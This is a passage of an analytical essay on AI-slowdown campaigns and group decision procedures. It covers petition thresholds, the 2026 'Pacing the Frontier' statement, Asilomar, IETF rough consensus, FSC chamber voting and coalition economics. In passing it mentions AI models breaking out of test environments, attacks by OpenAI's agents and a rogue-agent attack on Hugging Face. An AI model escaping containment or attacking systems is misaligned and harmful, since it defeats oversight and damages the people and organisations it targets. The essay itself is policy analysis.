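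Suppose each of 100 people will act only once a certain number of others have, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 acts first, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the threshold of 1 were 2 instead, the first person would still act but nobody would follow, even though the average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51.

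Let *F*(*r*) be the number of people whose threshold is *r* or less. If *r* people are acting now, *F*(*r*) people will act next, and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the original crowd, *F*(*r*) is *r* + 1 until everyone has joined. In the altered crowd, *F*(1) is 1, so the process stops after one person acts. A small turnout is therefore weak evidence that people are content, and a sudden large one is weak evidence that they have changed their minds.

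In the altered crowd, where two people have a threshold of 2, an organiser can persuade one of them to sign at the same time as the first person. Those two signatures are enough for the other to sign, three are enough for the person with a threshold of 3, and so on until all 100 have signed. Circulating a letter privately before publication has the same effect, because nobody has to be the only public signatory. Anonymous signing lowers the thresholds themselves. Well-known names probably help too, although the basic model counts everyone equally. Granovetter also worked through cases in which a friend's example counts for more than a stranger's.

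The model may partly explain why staff at AI companies became more outspoken. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter warning of weak safety oversight and asking for better whistleblower protection, as Robins-Early reported in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks*. Two years later, more than 1,100 people signed *Pacing the Frontier* by the end of its first day. But the 2024 letter criticised the signatories' employers. The 2026 statement addressed the government and had executives' names near the top, and an employee risks much less by signing something that her chief executive has signed.

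### Five campaigns

The best-known campaigns of these years asked for quite different things, and their wording settled some questions and left others open.

| Campaign | Request | Who signed | What the wording left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | All AI laboratories should stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months | More than 30,000 people, including Elon Musk | What should happen after six months |
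| Extinction statement, May 2023 | The world should make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority | AI experts and public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | What anyone should do |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and the public strongly supports it | Researchers, politicians and celebrities | Who judges whether scientists and the public agree |
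| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The US government should support international work on tools for pacing | Employees of AI companies | Who would slow down, when, by how much and on whose decision |
| Team Human, October 2026 | A global slowdown through international agreements | YouTube creators and members of the public | How much slower, and for how long |

The pause letter had the most exact wording, which was useful because anyone could check whether a laboratory had complied. The letter failed, as no leading laboratory stopped training for six months. Musk went on to found a competitor, xAI, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*.

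The extinction statement had no such test. Two months after it appeared, seven companies made non-binding safety commitments at the White House, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*. A British summit on AI safety and a US executive order requiring companies to disclose large training runs followed in the autumn, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #25*. The timing suggests that the statement may have helped, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already alarmed governments, and the pause letter had appeared only two months before the statement. President Trump revoked the executive order, the most concrete of these measures, in January 2025, about fifteen months after it was issued.

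The superintelligence statement used a much stronger word, "prohibition", but this did not make clear what signatories wanted. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* quotes Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who backed the statement, as saying it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which organised both this statement and the pause letter, contrasted useful AI tools with systems designed to replace people. Daily Sabah's *Prince Harry, Meghan join hundreds urging AI superintelligence ban* mentions a letter from the previous month that asked governments to agree on "red lines for AI" by the end of 2026 but left them to choose the lines.

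No government has imposed the prohibition. Representative Casar and Senator Sanders later proposed a bill with a similar aim, though it is unclear what role the statement played.

Team Human reached a different audience. Its page, *#TeamHuman*, lists video creators with more than 300 million combined subscribers and asks visitors to add their names. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) notes that the subscriber figure is not a count of unique people or signatures. The creators' reasons for joining vary widely. One cites the July attack on Hugging Face, another the environment, and a third misinformation. They can all support slowing down, but an agreement that dealt with rogue agents might do nothing about data centres' power use.

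The campaign plans to turn support into pressure on governments to track specialised chips and create an international watchdog. It collects postcodes so that it can send people's signatures to their own representatives. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the campaign, said in October that it would deliver the signatures to legislators. It had yet to do so when the campaign began, so the first weeks show only that popular creators were willing to promote the campaign to their audiences.

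### Pacing the Frontier

In the July statement, the signatories write that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could make capabilities grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They argue that society may therefore need the option of slowing development to gain time. But competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole frontier together. The signatories ask the US government to back international work on the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowing of automated AI development would require.

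The statement asks for the means to slow automated research to be developed, but not for them to be used. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the text doesn't call for a stop or a pause. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, commented that deliberate pacing is a potentially extreme measure that the world may never need, but that nobody could safely invent in the middle of a crisis.

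Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, which circulated before its release on 28 July. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 names that day. akrolsmir's copy from that day shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of signatories (267) were anonymous.

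The count then grew quickly and levelled off. It reached 1,224 the next day and 1,324 by early August, when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. Diario TI found 1,386 on 6 October. About 82 per cent of the October total had signed by the end of the first day. Only 62 people joined in the last nine weeks, although the leaders of four companies endorsed slowing down during that time. Most of the persuading must have happened before the public saw the list, and by September readers could learn very little from another signature.

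Most employees didn't sign. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a count by Andrew Trask that divides each company's signatures by its number of employees on LinkedIn. It gives 9.8 per cent for Anthropic, 3.3 per cent for OpenAI and 1.9 per cent for Google DeepMind, or about 4 per cent overall. The DeepMind share is probably too high, since some Google signatories work elsewhere in the company. Senior researchers were much more likely to sign than the average employee. The count doesn't show why the remaining 96 per cent didn't sign. They may disagree, may not have heard of the statement in time or may have high thresholds for signing.

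Anthropic and OpenAI both responded warmly, though OpenAI was more guarded. Anthropic said it supported the petition and noted that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed. OpenAI said that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Neither company promised to slow down or said what would make it do so. Signing may still have carried some legal risk, since an antitrust suit now cites the statement.

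The companies' support should also be read alongside other positions they took that month. Days earlier, a number of technology companies had signed a letter praising open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Willison notes that Anthropic didn't sign that letter. Three days after it appeared, Anthropic published its own position, saying it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models but warning that people could misuse them for cyberattacks or biological attacks. *Pacing the Frontier* doesn't explain how a limit would apply to models that have already left their developers' control.

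### What a thousand people agreed to

The signatories' comments show that they understood the request differently. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, wrote that "much more clarity will be needed" on what pacing means. Others were clear about what they wanted, but their plans were incompatible. The answers below are from comments on the statement's site, except Dean Ball's, which thezvi quotes.

| Question | One signatory's answer | Another signatory's answer |
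|---|---|---|
| Who slows down? | Everyone in the world, or it can't work (Saul Reynolds-Haertle, Anthropic) | The United States and China would be enough to begin with (Dean Ball, OpenAI) |
| When? | The present pace isn't dangerous yet (Jeremy Hadfield, Anthropic) | Every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future is frightening (David Clyde, OpenAI) |
| By how much? | Perhaps an indefinite ban on AI development (Micah Carroll, OpenAI) | Research continues at the same pace, with more of it devoted to safety (Grace Atwood, Anthropic) |
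| Who decides? | Companies should start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved (John Schulman, Thinking Machines) | Binding regulation, because voluntary commitments aren't enough (Francesca Surraco, Anthropic) |

Only 70 of the first 1,134 signatories left comments, so nobody can tell how common each view is. Some commenters had doubts about pacing itself. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worried many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while its competitors advanced.

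A more exact statement would have lost some of these people. Suppose 1,000 people have firm views on the four questions in the table, each with two possible answers, and they split evenly and independently on each one. A text that settled one question would suit 500 of them, and one that settled all four would suit about 62. The real loss would be smaller, because opinions cluster and people often sign things they only partly agree with. But organisers who want a long list of signatures still have a strong reason to leave questions open.

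According to thezvi, the drafters did this on purpose and were right to. The blog praises them for separating preparation from action, for choosing "pacing" over older words such as "pause", and for not spelling out the worst dangers. It argues that the statement said about as much as it could without losing important signatories. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, went through the text clause by clause and was more critical. He thought the phrase "address emerging risks" would make the public think of models that sometimes break out of their test environments, while many signatories had human extinction in mind.

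Both of them have a point, but they are judging the statement by different uses. The list of signatories is strong evidence that AI researchers are worried and want the option to slow down, and the vague wording does little to weaken that evidence. The list is much weaker as a mandate for any particular policy. Nobody could fairly say that Moore supports American companies slowing down first, or that Hadfield supports slowing down now. Team Human nevertheless cites the July signatories on its site, next to its demand to slow down AI. Diario TI is more careful, and notes that people who agree on the need for controls may still disagree about their scope, timing and method.

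### After the launch

Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist who studied protests from Cairo to New York, argued in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that growing quickly puts movements at a disadvantage. The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months on its logistics, and in doing so learned to make decisions and settle disputes together. A movement that gathers a crowd online in a few days doesn't get that practice. When the situation changes, it may have no accepted way to choose new tactics or a negotiator, so it repeats what worked the first time. Tufekci calls this a tactical freeze. She also argued that a large crowd is a much weaker sign of strong organisation now that crowds are easier to gather.

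*Pacing the Frontier* shares some of these weaknesses. It set no deadline, named nobody to negotiate for the signatories, and did not indicate what they would do if Washington ignored them. A week after its release, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to discuss frontier models, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The meeting produced a voluntary framework for reviewing models. Some signatories ran companies that took part, but the other thousand had no representative. Those who wanted to go further had to act alone, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in September after signing the July statement.

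The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, did change its tactics when the pause letter failed. In 2025 it chose a narrower target, superintelligence. In March 2026 it helped bring together unions, faith groups, progressives and conservatives such as Steve Bannon behind 34 principles for AI, according to TAG24. It also spent $8 million on advertising to voters in five American states. The institute could do this because it already had money and staff, including people whose job is to decide what to do next. This fits Tufekci's argument, since the 30,000 people who signed the letter in 2023 didn't gain any ability to act together by signing it.

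That gives the organisers a lot of power over what the names come to mean. *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an early-1970s essay by the political scientist and activist Jo Freeman, describes something similar in the American women's movement. Many of the movement's groups refused to have leaders but ended up with them, usually a circle of friends who talked between meetings. Because these leaders hadn't been elected, the other members couldn't vote them out. Journalists also picked spokespeople for groups that hadn't chosen their own.

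Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the language of the July statement, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), but he didn't specify which words. The company's advice may have made the text more practical or merely more comfortable for OpenAI, but people reading a statement from employees wouldn't have guessed that one of the employers had helped shape it. In a smaller example of such influence, which thezvi quotes, the OpenAI employee known online as roon said he had signed with his real name and the organisers preferred his pseudonym. The press mostly wrote about the chief executives and chief scientists who signed.

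Freeman's criticism applies less well to signing a petition. Signatories don't meet as a group, and each could read the whole text before signing. The hidden influence lies with the people who draft the text and those who interpret it afterwards. Team Human is more open about its leadership. It names its three founders, so supporters know who runs the campaign even if they have no say in choosing them. It also says that creators weren't paid to join, though it acknowledges that the Center for AI Safety separately sponsors videos about AI safety.

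Defenders of open letters can reply that none of this matters much, because a letter only has to make officials discuss a subject they would prefer to avoid, and others can work out the detailed rules. The July statement did change some informed opinions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who writes about the future of advanced AI, raised his estimate of the chance that the world will choose wisely, largely because of the statement. Learning that so many people would sign may have influenced him as much as the text did.

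The statement's effect on Washington is harder to judge. On 29 September, two months after the statement, President Trump and six companies signed the voluntary White House accord that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #83*. Trump had earlier dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as "a hoax". *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) cites the coming elections, attacks by OpenAI's agents and warnings from former employees as part of the background to his change of tone. In one poll, more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who wanted stricter rules on AI. The statement may have contributed, but the White House would have faced strong pressure without it.

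The accord also differed from what the signatories had requested. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set best practices, and the document recommends internal controls and outside auditors. These measures could make individual companies safer, but they don't amount to an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development across the whole frontier. The 2023 extinction statement was similarly followed by company promises and a disclosure rule that the next president removed. In both cases, the issue reached the agenda, but people other than the signatories decided how to respond.

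The signatories of one staff letter did get most of what they asked for. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, about 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought him back and resigned. He returned within days, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. These employees organised even faster than the signatories of 2026, which does not fit a simple reading of Tufekci. But they made two clear demands that the board could meet immediately, and they could do serious damage if it refused. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for years of work by many governments, so its supporters were always likely to receive a partial offer. When the accord arrived, they had no agreed way to accept it, reject it or ask for more.

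## How a loose group reaches a decision

A petition records only the people who agree with it. *Pacing the Frontier* had no fixed list of voters and no way to record opposition, so its signatures could not settle what AI companies' employees would do. To make a decision, a group needs a membership list, an agenda, a rule for closing debate, a record of the result and a way to reopen the question.

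The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which lets timber from well-managed forests carry its label, has written rules on all of these. The examples below come from its *Rules of Procedure for the General Assembly 2025* (2025).

| Element | What it settles | FSC's version |
|---|---|---|
| Membership list | Who may vote | Members approve the list, and only those who have paid their fees can vote. |
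| Agenda | Which questions come up, and when | Members rank the policy motions beforehand, and nobody may add a new one during the week. |
| Closing debate | When talking stops and voting starts | Any member may call for a vote, and a simple majority can end the debate unless the presiding officer sees strong interest in continuing. |
| Record | What the group decided | The secretariat keeps evidence of the votes, and an outside party certifies the results. |
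| Reopening | What happens if a decision turns out badly | The board cannot change a decision, but must report to members if it proves impossible to carry out or has unwanted side effects. |

Without rules like these, the losing side can easily dispute the result. If anyone can turn up and vote, the losers will bring more people next time. If debate has no end, a patient minority can keep talking until everyone else leaves. And members who can't revisit a bad decision have good reason to avoid making any.

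### What a decision costs

A group must also choose how many of its members have to agree. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock examined that choice in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine a person choosing a voting rule before she knows how particular votes will affect her.

A member choosing a voting rule has to weigh the harm she expects from decisions that go against her against the time and effort of reaching agreement. The expected harm falls as the rule requires more people to agree, and reaches zero under unanimity because she can then block anything. The effort rises steeply near unanimity. If all 20 members of a group must agree, each can demand most of the benefit in return for a yes, because the others can't proceed without that vote. If 15 are enough, the others can turn to someone else when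 one member asks for too much.

The best decision rule is the one with the lowest total cost. The figures below are invented and are given in millions of dollars for one member of a group of 20.

| Members who must agree | Expected cost of being outvoted | Cost of reaching agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| 15 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| 18 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| 20 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

This member would want a rule of 15. If a more serious subject tripled the harm of being outvoted, the totals would be 125, 55, 40 and 80, and she would prefer a rule of 18. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to insist on near-unanimity when a decision could damage their property or rights, and to accept less for ordinary public services. A developer would probably want near-unanimity before the group could limit its training runs.

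Unanimity can fail even if nobody bargains. If each of 20 members independently accepts a text with probability 0.95, the chance that all of them accept it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Under a three-quarters rule, the text would pass almost every time. The table also shows the results for a probability of 0.8.

| Rule | Each accepts with probability 0.95 | Each accepts with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
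| All 20 | 36% | 1% |
| At least 18 of 20 | 92% | 21% |
| At least 15 of 20 | Over 99.9% | 80% |
| All 3 in a group of three | 86% | 51% |

Real members influence one another and can redraft a text that fails, so their chances of agreeing may be better than this. They may also be worse, because a member who is satisfied with the text can still reject it to seek a concession. Either way, three companies can work by unanimity much more easily than 20, which helps OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as they plan their standards authority.

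Similarly, in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock advise keeping the deciding group as small as possible while still including the people the problem affects. For AI, these aims conflict, because a few companies could decide quickly but a disaster could harm almost anyone. The zero in the table's last row applies only to people with a vote, since unanimity doesn't protect anyone else.

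Another weakness of majority rule is that a voluntary group, unlike a town, can't make outvoted members obey. An outvoted developer can leave and carry on training. The others can't make up for the loss by finding another vote, because the developer still has its computers and models.

### The pause in genetic research

In 1974, biologists stopped some of their own work without any authority ordering them to. The work involved recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined from different organisms. In June 1973, at a research meeting in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer had described an enzyme that made the joining much easier. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), two researchers then asked to discuss the hazards, and the meeting's chairs found time on the last morning. Within about half an hour, the participants who had not yet left voted to ask the US National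 Academy of Sciences to set up a committee.

The Academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already postponed a risky experiment after a colleague telephoned to object. Berg chose six others to form a committee with him, and they met for a day in April 1974. In July, the committee asked scientists throughout the world to join its members in deferring two types of experiment. One type could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other attached DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause tumours, to DNA from other viruses or to plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that can move between bacteria. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of the research, to appoint advisers to write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early the next year.

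This moratorium held until the meeting even though nobody had asked the wider field to vote on it. It held partly because its terms were clear. Each laboratory could tell whether its experiments were on the list, and everyone knew roughly when the question would come up again. Those who called for the moratorium were leading experimenters who were giving up work of their own. Most basic research depended on public money, so a laboratory that openly defied the moratorium might have lost its funding.

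The way scientists earn credit probably helped the moratorium hold too. Fredrickson notes that a researcher who wants recognition has to publish a full report of the evidence, so a biologist who broke the moratorium could gain little from the experiment without making it public. By contrast, an AI developer can train a model in secret and still profit by selling the results.

The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg drew up the final guest list, and no organisation had official representatives. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* lists 155 participants, including 51 from institutions outside the United States and 21 from the news media. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, warned the participants at the start that if they couldn't reach a consensus, there was nobody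 else to turn to.

Panels of specialists were assigned to prepare working papers in advance. One panel misunderstood the timetable and had to start writing the night before the conference opened. At the end of the third day, the organisers drafted a provisional statement. In the final session, the participants debated it section by section, proposed changes and voted on the amended proposals by a show of hands. The organisers then redrafted the text to reflect the votes and later written comments. The participants had settled the main principles but never voted on the final wording.

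*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) allowed most of the research to go ahead. It set out four levels of containment, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to isolated rooms with air locks, and matched each type of experiment to a level. It ruled out a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. Scientists were to use the statement as a guide until national bodies had written their own codes. The organisers also proposed annual meetings to reassess the risks.

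The participants did not agree on enforcement, at least in part because they ran out of time. They never discussed the fifth section of the draft, and the organisers left it out of the final statement, partly because it mainly suited American institutions. The organisers thought somebody should monitor compliance, so they attached a possible way to do this to their own report.

The statement also left out the ethics of altering living things, although the conference had a session on ethical and legal concerns. Lewis (2009) argues that Asilomar succeeded because its organisers concentrated on preventing a threat to public health, a problem that science could in principle solve. But this choice also postponed the argument about ethics. Some of the strongest critics of the research stayed away and sent an open letter accusing molecular biologists of making a decision that belonged partly to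 the public.

The NIH's advisers first met immediately after Asilomar and published guidelines in July 1976, following a public review of a draft. The scientists' own restraint therefore had to last only until a government agency could take over. By the time the guidelines appeared, towns, states and Congress were starting to take up the questions that the conference had avoided. Fredrickson describes about five years of angry hearings, draft laws and attempts to stop the research in court. But the Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder* reports that the biosafety protocols agreed at Asilomar are still in force in the United States.

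### Answering objections instead of counting them

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that let computers communicate over the internet. It has participants but no formal members, so nobody can say who could vote. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains how its working groups are supposed to decide by "rough consensus" rather than by vote.

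Suppose a group must choose between two data formats. If the chair asks whether everyone is happy with format A, some engineers will always say no because they prefer something else. Resnick advises the chair to ask whether anyone can't live with format A, and why. The group then examines each objection. It may change the design or conclude that the flaw is real but not worth fixing. Once the group has properly considered the objection, the chair can declare rough consensus even if the objector is still unhappy. The objector should get a reasoned explanation and can appeal.

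Rough consensus depends on the arguments, not on the number of people on each side. In one of Resnick's examples, 100 participants want to approve a protocol and a few warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus. In another, an engineer loses an argument in a small expert group and recruits 100 colleagues, some of them from sales and marketing, to send messages of support. The chair asks whether they have any new information, and they don't reply. The chair can still find rough consensus against all 100. A petition with many signatures would carry no extra weight in such a group unless someone could explain the case for it.

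Chairs sometimes ask people to hum for the option they prefer. The hum is only meant to show where to begin the discussion, and unlike a show of hands, it gives no count that people could treat as a vote.

This procedure relies heavily on the chair, who must understand the technology and judge whether an answer is good enough. Resnick was also describing an ideal, and he wrote the document because IETF groups were increasingly letting majorities win without addressing minority concerns. He particularly disliked deals in which two people each drop an objection to the other's proposal, because the final design then contains both flaws. Companies negotiating over AI safety would often be tempted to make such deals.

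IETF standards are voluntary. Companies usually adopt them because their products are worth more if they work with everyone else's, so a good standard needs little enforcement.

### A veto for each chamber

FSC does count votes, but it first divides its members into economic, social and environmental chambers. For a motion to pass, it must meet three conditions:

- Members holding more than half of the voting power in each chamber cast a vote.
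- A simple majority of the votes in each chamber is in favour.
- At least two-thirds of all the votes are in favour.

Votes carry different weights, and abstentions are excluded when calculating either majority. The examples below assume that the chambers have equal weight and that everyone votes yes or no.

| Economic | Social | Environmental | Overall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 75% | 70% | Fails in the social chamber |
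| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | Fails to reach two-thirds overall |
| 80% | 55% | 70% | 68% | Passes |

On these assumptions, half of one chamber can block a motion with only a sixth of the total vote. Neither companies nor environmental groups can outvote the other by recruiting more members. Opponents can also defeat a motion by staying away, because an abstention counts towards the first condition but a missing vote does not. FSC may extend the voting period if too few people take part.

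The veto encourages members to negotiate before they vote. The rules for an earlier assembly (FSC, 2021) required the three people proposing and seconding a motion to include someone from each chamber. In 2025, each chamber could choose only one motion for amendment during the week of the assembly, and an amendment needed signed support from at least ten members of every chamber. FSC says a motion that meets all the voting conditions has consensus, which it defines as the absence of sustained opposition. The IETF would not accept that definition, since a motion can pass at FSC with a serious objection unanswered.

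### What could work for AI

Asilomar is a precedent for AI developers because scientists stopped dangerous work before an accident forced them to. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* objects that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. The biologists were competitive too. Fredrickson describes how James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, told a young virologist the ways Watson could force him to hand over virus samples. But recombinant DNA had no practical applications in 1975, so the biologists weren't giving up sales. Anthropic and OpenAI would be giving up sales that their investors would notice.

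AI also has no public funder like the NIH, which can attach conditions to much of the money in its field. An AI moratorium would therefore be harder to start and much harder to turn into lasting rules.

Developers could still copy how the biologists wrote their request. OpenAI and Anthropic chose separately which training to pause in August 2026, and restarted on their own terms. A committee of their researchers could instead have listed the types of training or testing that every developer should defer and set a date for a meeting to decide what safeguards would allow the work to resume. Engineers at each company would then have known whether they were following the request, which they can't tell if it only says "slow down."

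Rough consensus would suit stag hunts, in which every developer gains if all of them do the same thing, such as using a common format for incident reports or a shared method of testing containment. It would suit a limit on the pace of training less well, because that is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer gains by breaking the limit whatever the others do. A chair also could not settle the most important objection to a limit by technical argument. If a developer said that the limit would make it lose its lead, the others might agree that this was true and still want the limit.

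Chamber voting could give researchers and campaign groups real power, but FSC's process is slow. Members had to submit motions by 31 January 2025 for a vote in late October. Amodei forecasts that a far more dangerous swarm of agents could appear in about that length of time. A body dealing with AI would need a faster procedure for emergencies, perhaps one that let a small committee order a short pause, which the chambers would then have to confirm or cancel.

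A veto's usefulness also depends on what happens when the group decides nothing. If developers have no common rule and can't agree on one, each carries on as before. A civil society chamber could therefore use its veto to block a weak rule but not to secure a strong one. The veto would be much more useful if developers had already agreed not to start certain training runs without the body's approval, because those runs would then have to wait until the group agreed. But developers would be far more reluctant to join on those terms.

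Buchanan and Tullock argue that members of a very mixed group fear being outvoted, so they demand rules close to unanimity, but their differences also make unanimity unusually hard to reach. They conclude that such groups should decide fewer things together. For an AI body, that would mean starting with a short list of dangers that companies and their critics both want to prevent.

### Consultation without a vote

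Large technology companies have already tried working with civil society through the Partnership on AI, which they founded in 2016 to discuss the responsible use of AI. By 2020 it had more than 100 member organisations, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights groups, according to abangtechco's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020), a repost of a VentureBeat article.

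The digital rights organisation Access Now joined the Partnership on AI and resigned in October 2020, after about a year. In *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it said it hoped to help create and enforce ways of holding people accountable for harm, and described ethical principles as only a first step towards binding safeguards.

In its resignation letter, Access Now said that it had valued the conversations but that civil society's role was shrinking. It had not found that the Partnership changed companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also said members disagreed too deeply to produce anything useful to its work. Access Now wanted a ban on facial recognition and other technologies that allow mass surveillance, and saw no prospect of the Partnership supporting one.

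The Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, told VentureBeat that the organisation worked closely with technology companies to adjust their behaviour. Outsiders had trouble judging such claims because, as VentureBeat noted, the Partnership rarely revealed which members had contributed to its policy papers. Readers could not tell whether a company had supported a recommendation or was merely a member of the Partnership.

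Access Now's first complaint was about power. Non-profits made up most of the membership, but a majority gives them little power if companies can ignore the outcome. A single FSC chamber has more control with only a third of the votes. Access Now's second complaint, about a ban on facial recognition, would have remained under a different voting rule. Companies could have vetoed the ban in a system of chambers, and Access Now might have left anyway. An organisation that wants a complete ban may achieve more by lobbying governments, as Access Now decided to do.

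### Who is entitled to decide

Even when a group follows a sound procedure, the wrong people may be making the decision. Karpf accepts that Amodei probably means what he says about the dangers of AI, but argues that the industry should not shape its own regulation even if its leaders mean well. In his view, Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, and the company would revise them if they got in its way. He points out that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, a rule that would burden Anthropic less than other companies. Karpf would rather see public authorities enforce the law more aggressively, and cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could already do so.

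The developers' best reply is that only they know what their unreleased models can do, how training works and which safeguards have failed. A regulator outside the company could not have found the faulty training tasks that Anthropic discovered during its April freeze. Officials who set a limit without such knowledge might stop harmless work and miss dangerous work. Baltimore's warning at Asilomar rested on a similar belief, that the experts in the room had to settle the matter themselves.

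But the biologists at Asilomar needed help from specialists in infection and ecology. Fredrickson writes that many molecular biologists had only basic training in handling dangerous microbes. Berg and colleagues admitted that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survived in the outside world, and that the people building new DNA molecules did not usually study this. AI developers may likewise understand their models better than anyone else and still know less than a bank, a hospital or a power company about what would happen if those models attacked its systems.

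Developers can also share their test results with outsiders, who can then take part in the decision or make it themselves. Developers' claim to special knowledge is therefore a good reason to include them in the decision and require them to disclose what they know, but it is a poor reason to exclude everyone else, especially when a company has chosen to keep the information secret.

Some of the questions are not technical. During the dispute over recombinant DNA, Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* asked who decides when ordinary human variation becomes a genetic "defect", a question no experiment could answer. In AI, engineers can estimate how likely a training run is to go wrong, but their expertise doesn't determine how much risk other people should accept in return for faster medical research or a company's profits. The people who would bear that risk have at least as strong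 a claim to decide as the engineers do.

A first joint response will probably come from the developers, because they can stop a training run tomorrow, while a wider body might need years to form. The biologists were in the same position in 1974. Their committee had no public mandate when it asked for a pause, but in the same letter it asked a government agency for guidelines. By 1979, after years of public argument, the advisory committee that oversaw those guidelines had added members with a wider range of views.

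## How many take part and how much they promise

Once a group can make decisions, it has to choose how many developers an agreement will cover (its breadth) and how much it will change what they would otherwise do (its depth). Developers signed four main safety agreements between 2023 and 2026, and the leading companies could keep many of the promises in them by carrying on as before.

### Why large coalitions tend to achieve little

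In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied how many countries would stay in an environmental treaty if nobody could force them to. He looked for a stable coalition, a group that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The model also works with developers in place of countries.

The simplest version of the model has *N* identical developers. A developer that restrains itself gives up *c* and provides a benefit of *b* to every developer, including itself. As in the earlier example of free-riding, *b* is less than *c* but *c* is less than *Nb*, so no developer restrains itself alone, although all would gain if everyone did.

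Suppose *k* developers form a coalition and decide together. If they all restrain themselves, each gets *kb* − *c*, so they restrain themselves only if *kb* is more than *c*. The stable coalition has the smallest *k* for which this is true.

Let *N* be 20, *c* be 1 and *b* be 0.3. Three members would each get 0.9 − 1, or −0.1, so they wouldn't go ahead. Four members would each get 1.2 − 1, or 0.2. If one of the four left, the other three would stop restraining themselves and the leaver would lose its 0.2, so all four stay. An outsider gets 1.2 without restraining itself. If it joined, it would get 1.5 − 1, or 0.5, so it stays out.

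The table shows what happens as restraint becomes less valuable.

| Benefit *b* | Stable coalition | Gain per member | Gain per outsider | Total gain | Total if all 20 took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.15 | 7 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 14 | 40 |
| 0.06 | 17 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 3.4 | 4 |

When *b* is 0.06, 17 of the 20 developers take part, but each member gains only 0.02. Members stay because if one left, the rest would no longer find the agreement worth keeping. In a coalition of 17, that can be true only if every member is close to breaking even. Barrett concludes that large coalitions last where they achieve little, and that most parties stay out where cooperation could achieve a lot.

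### Where AI may differ

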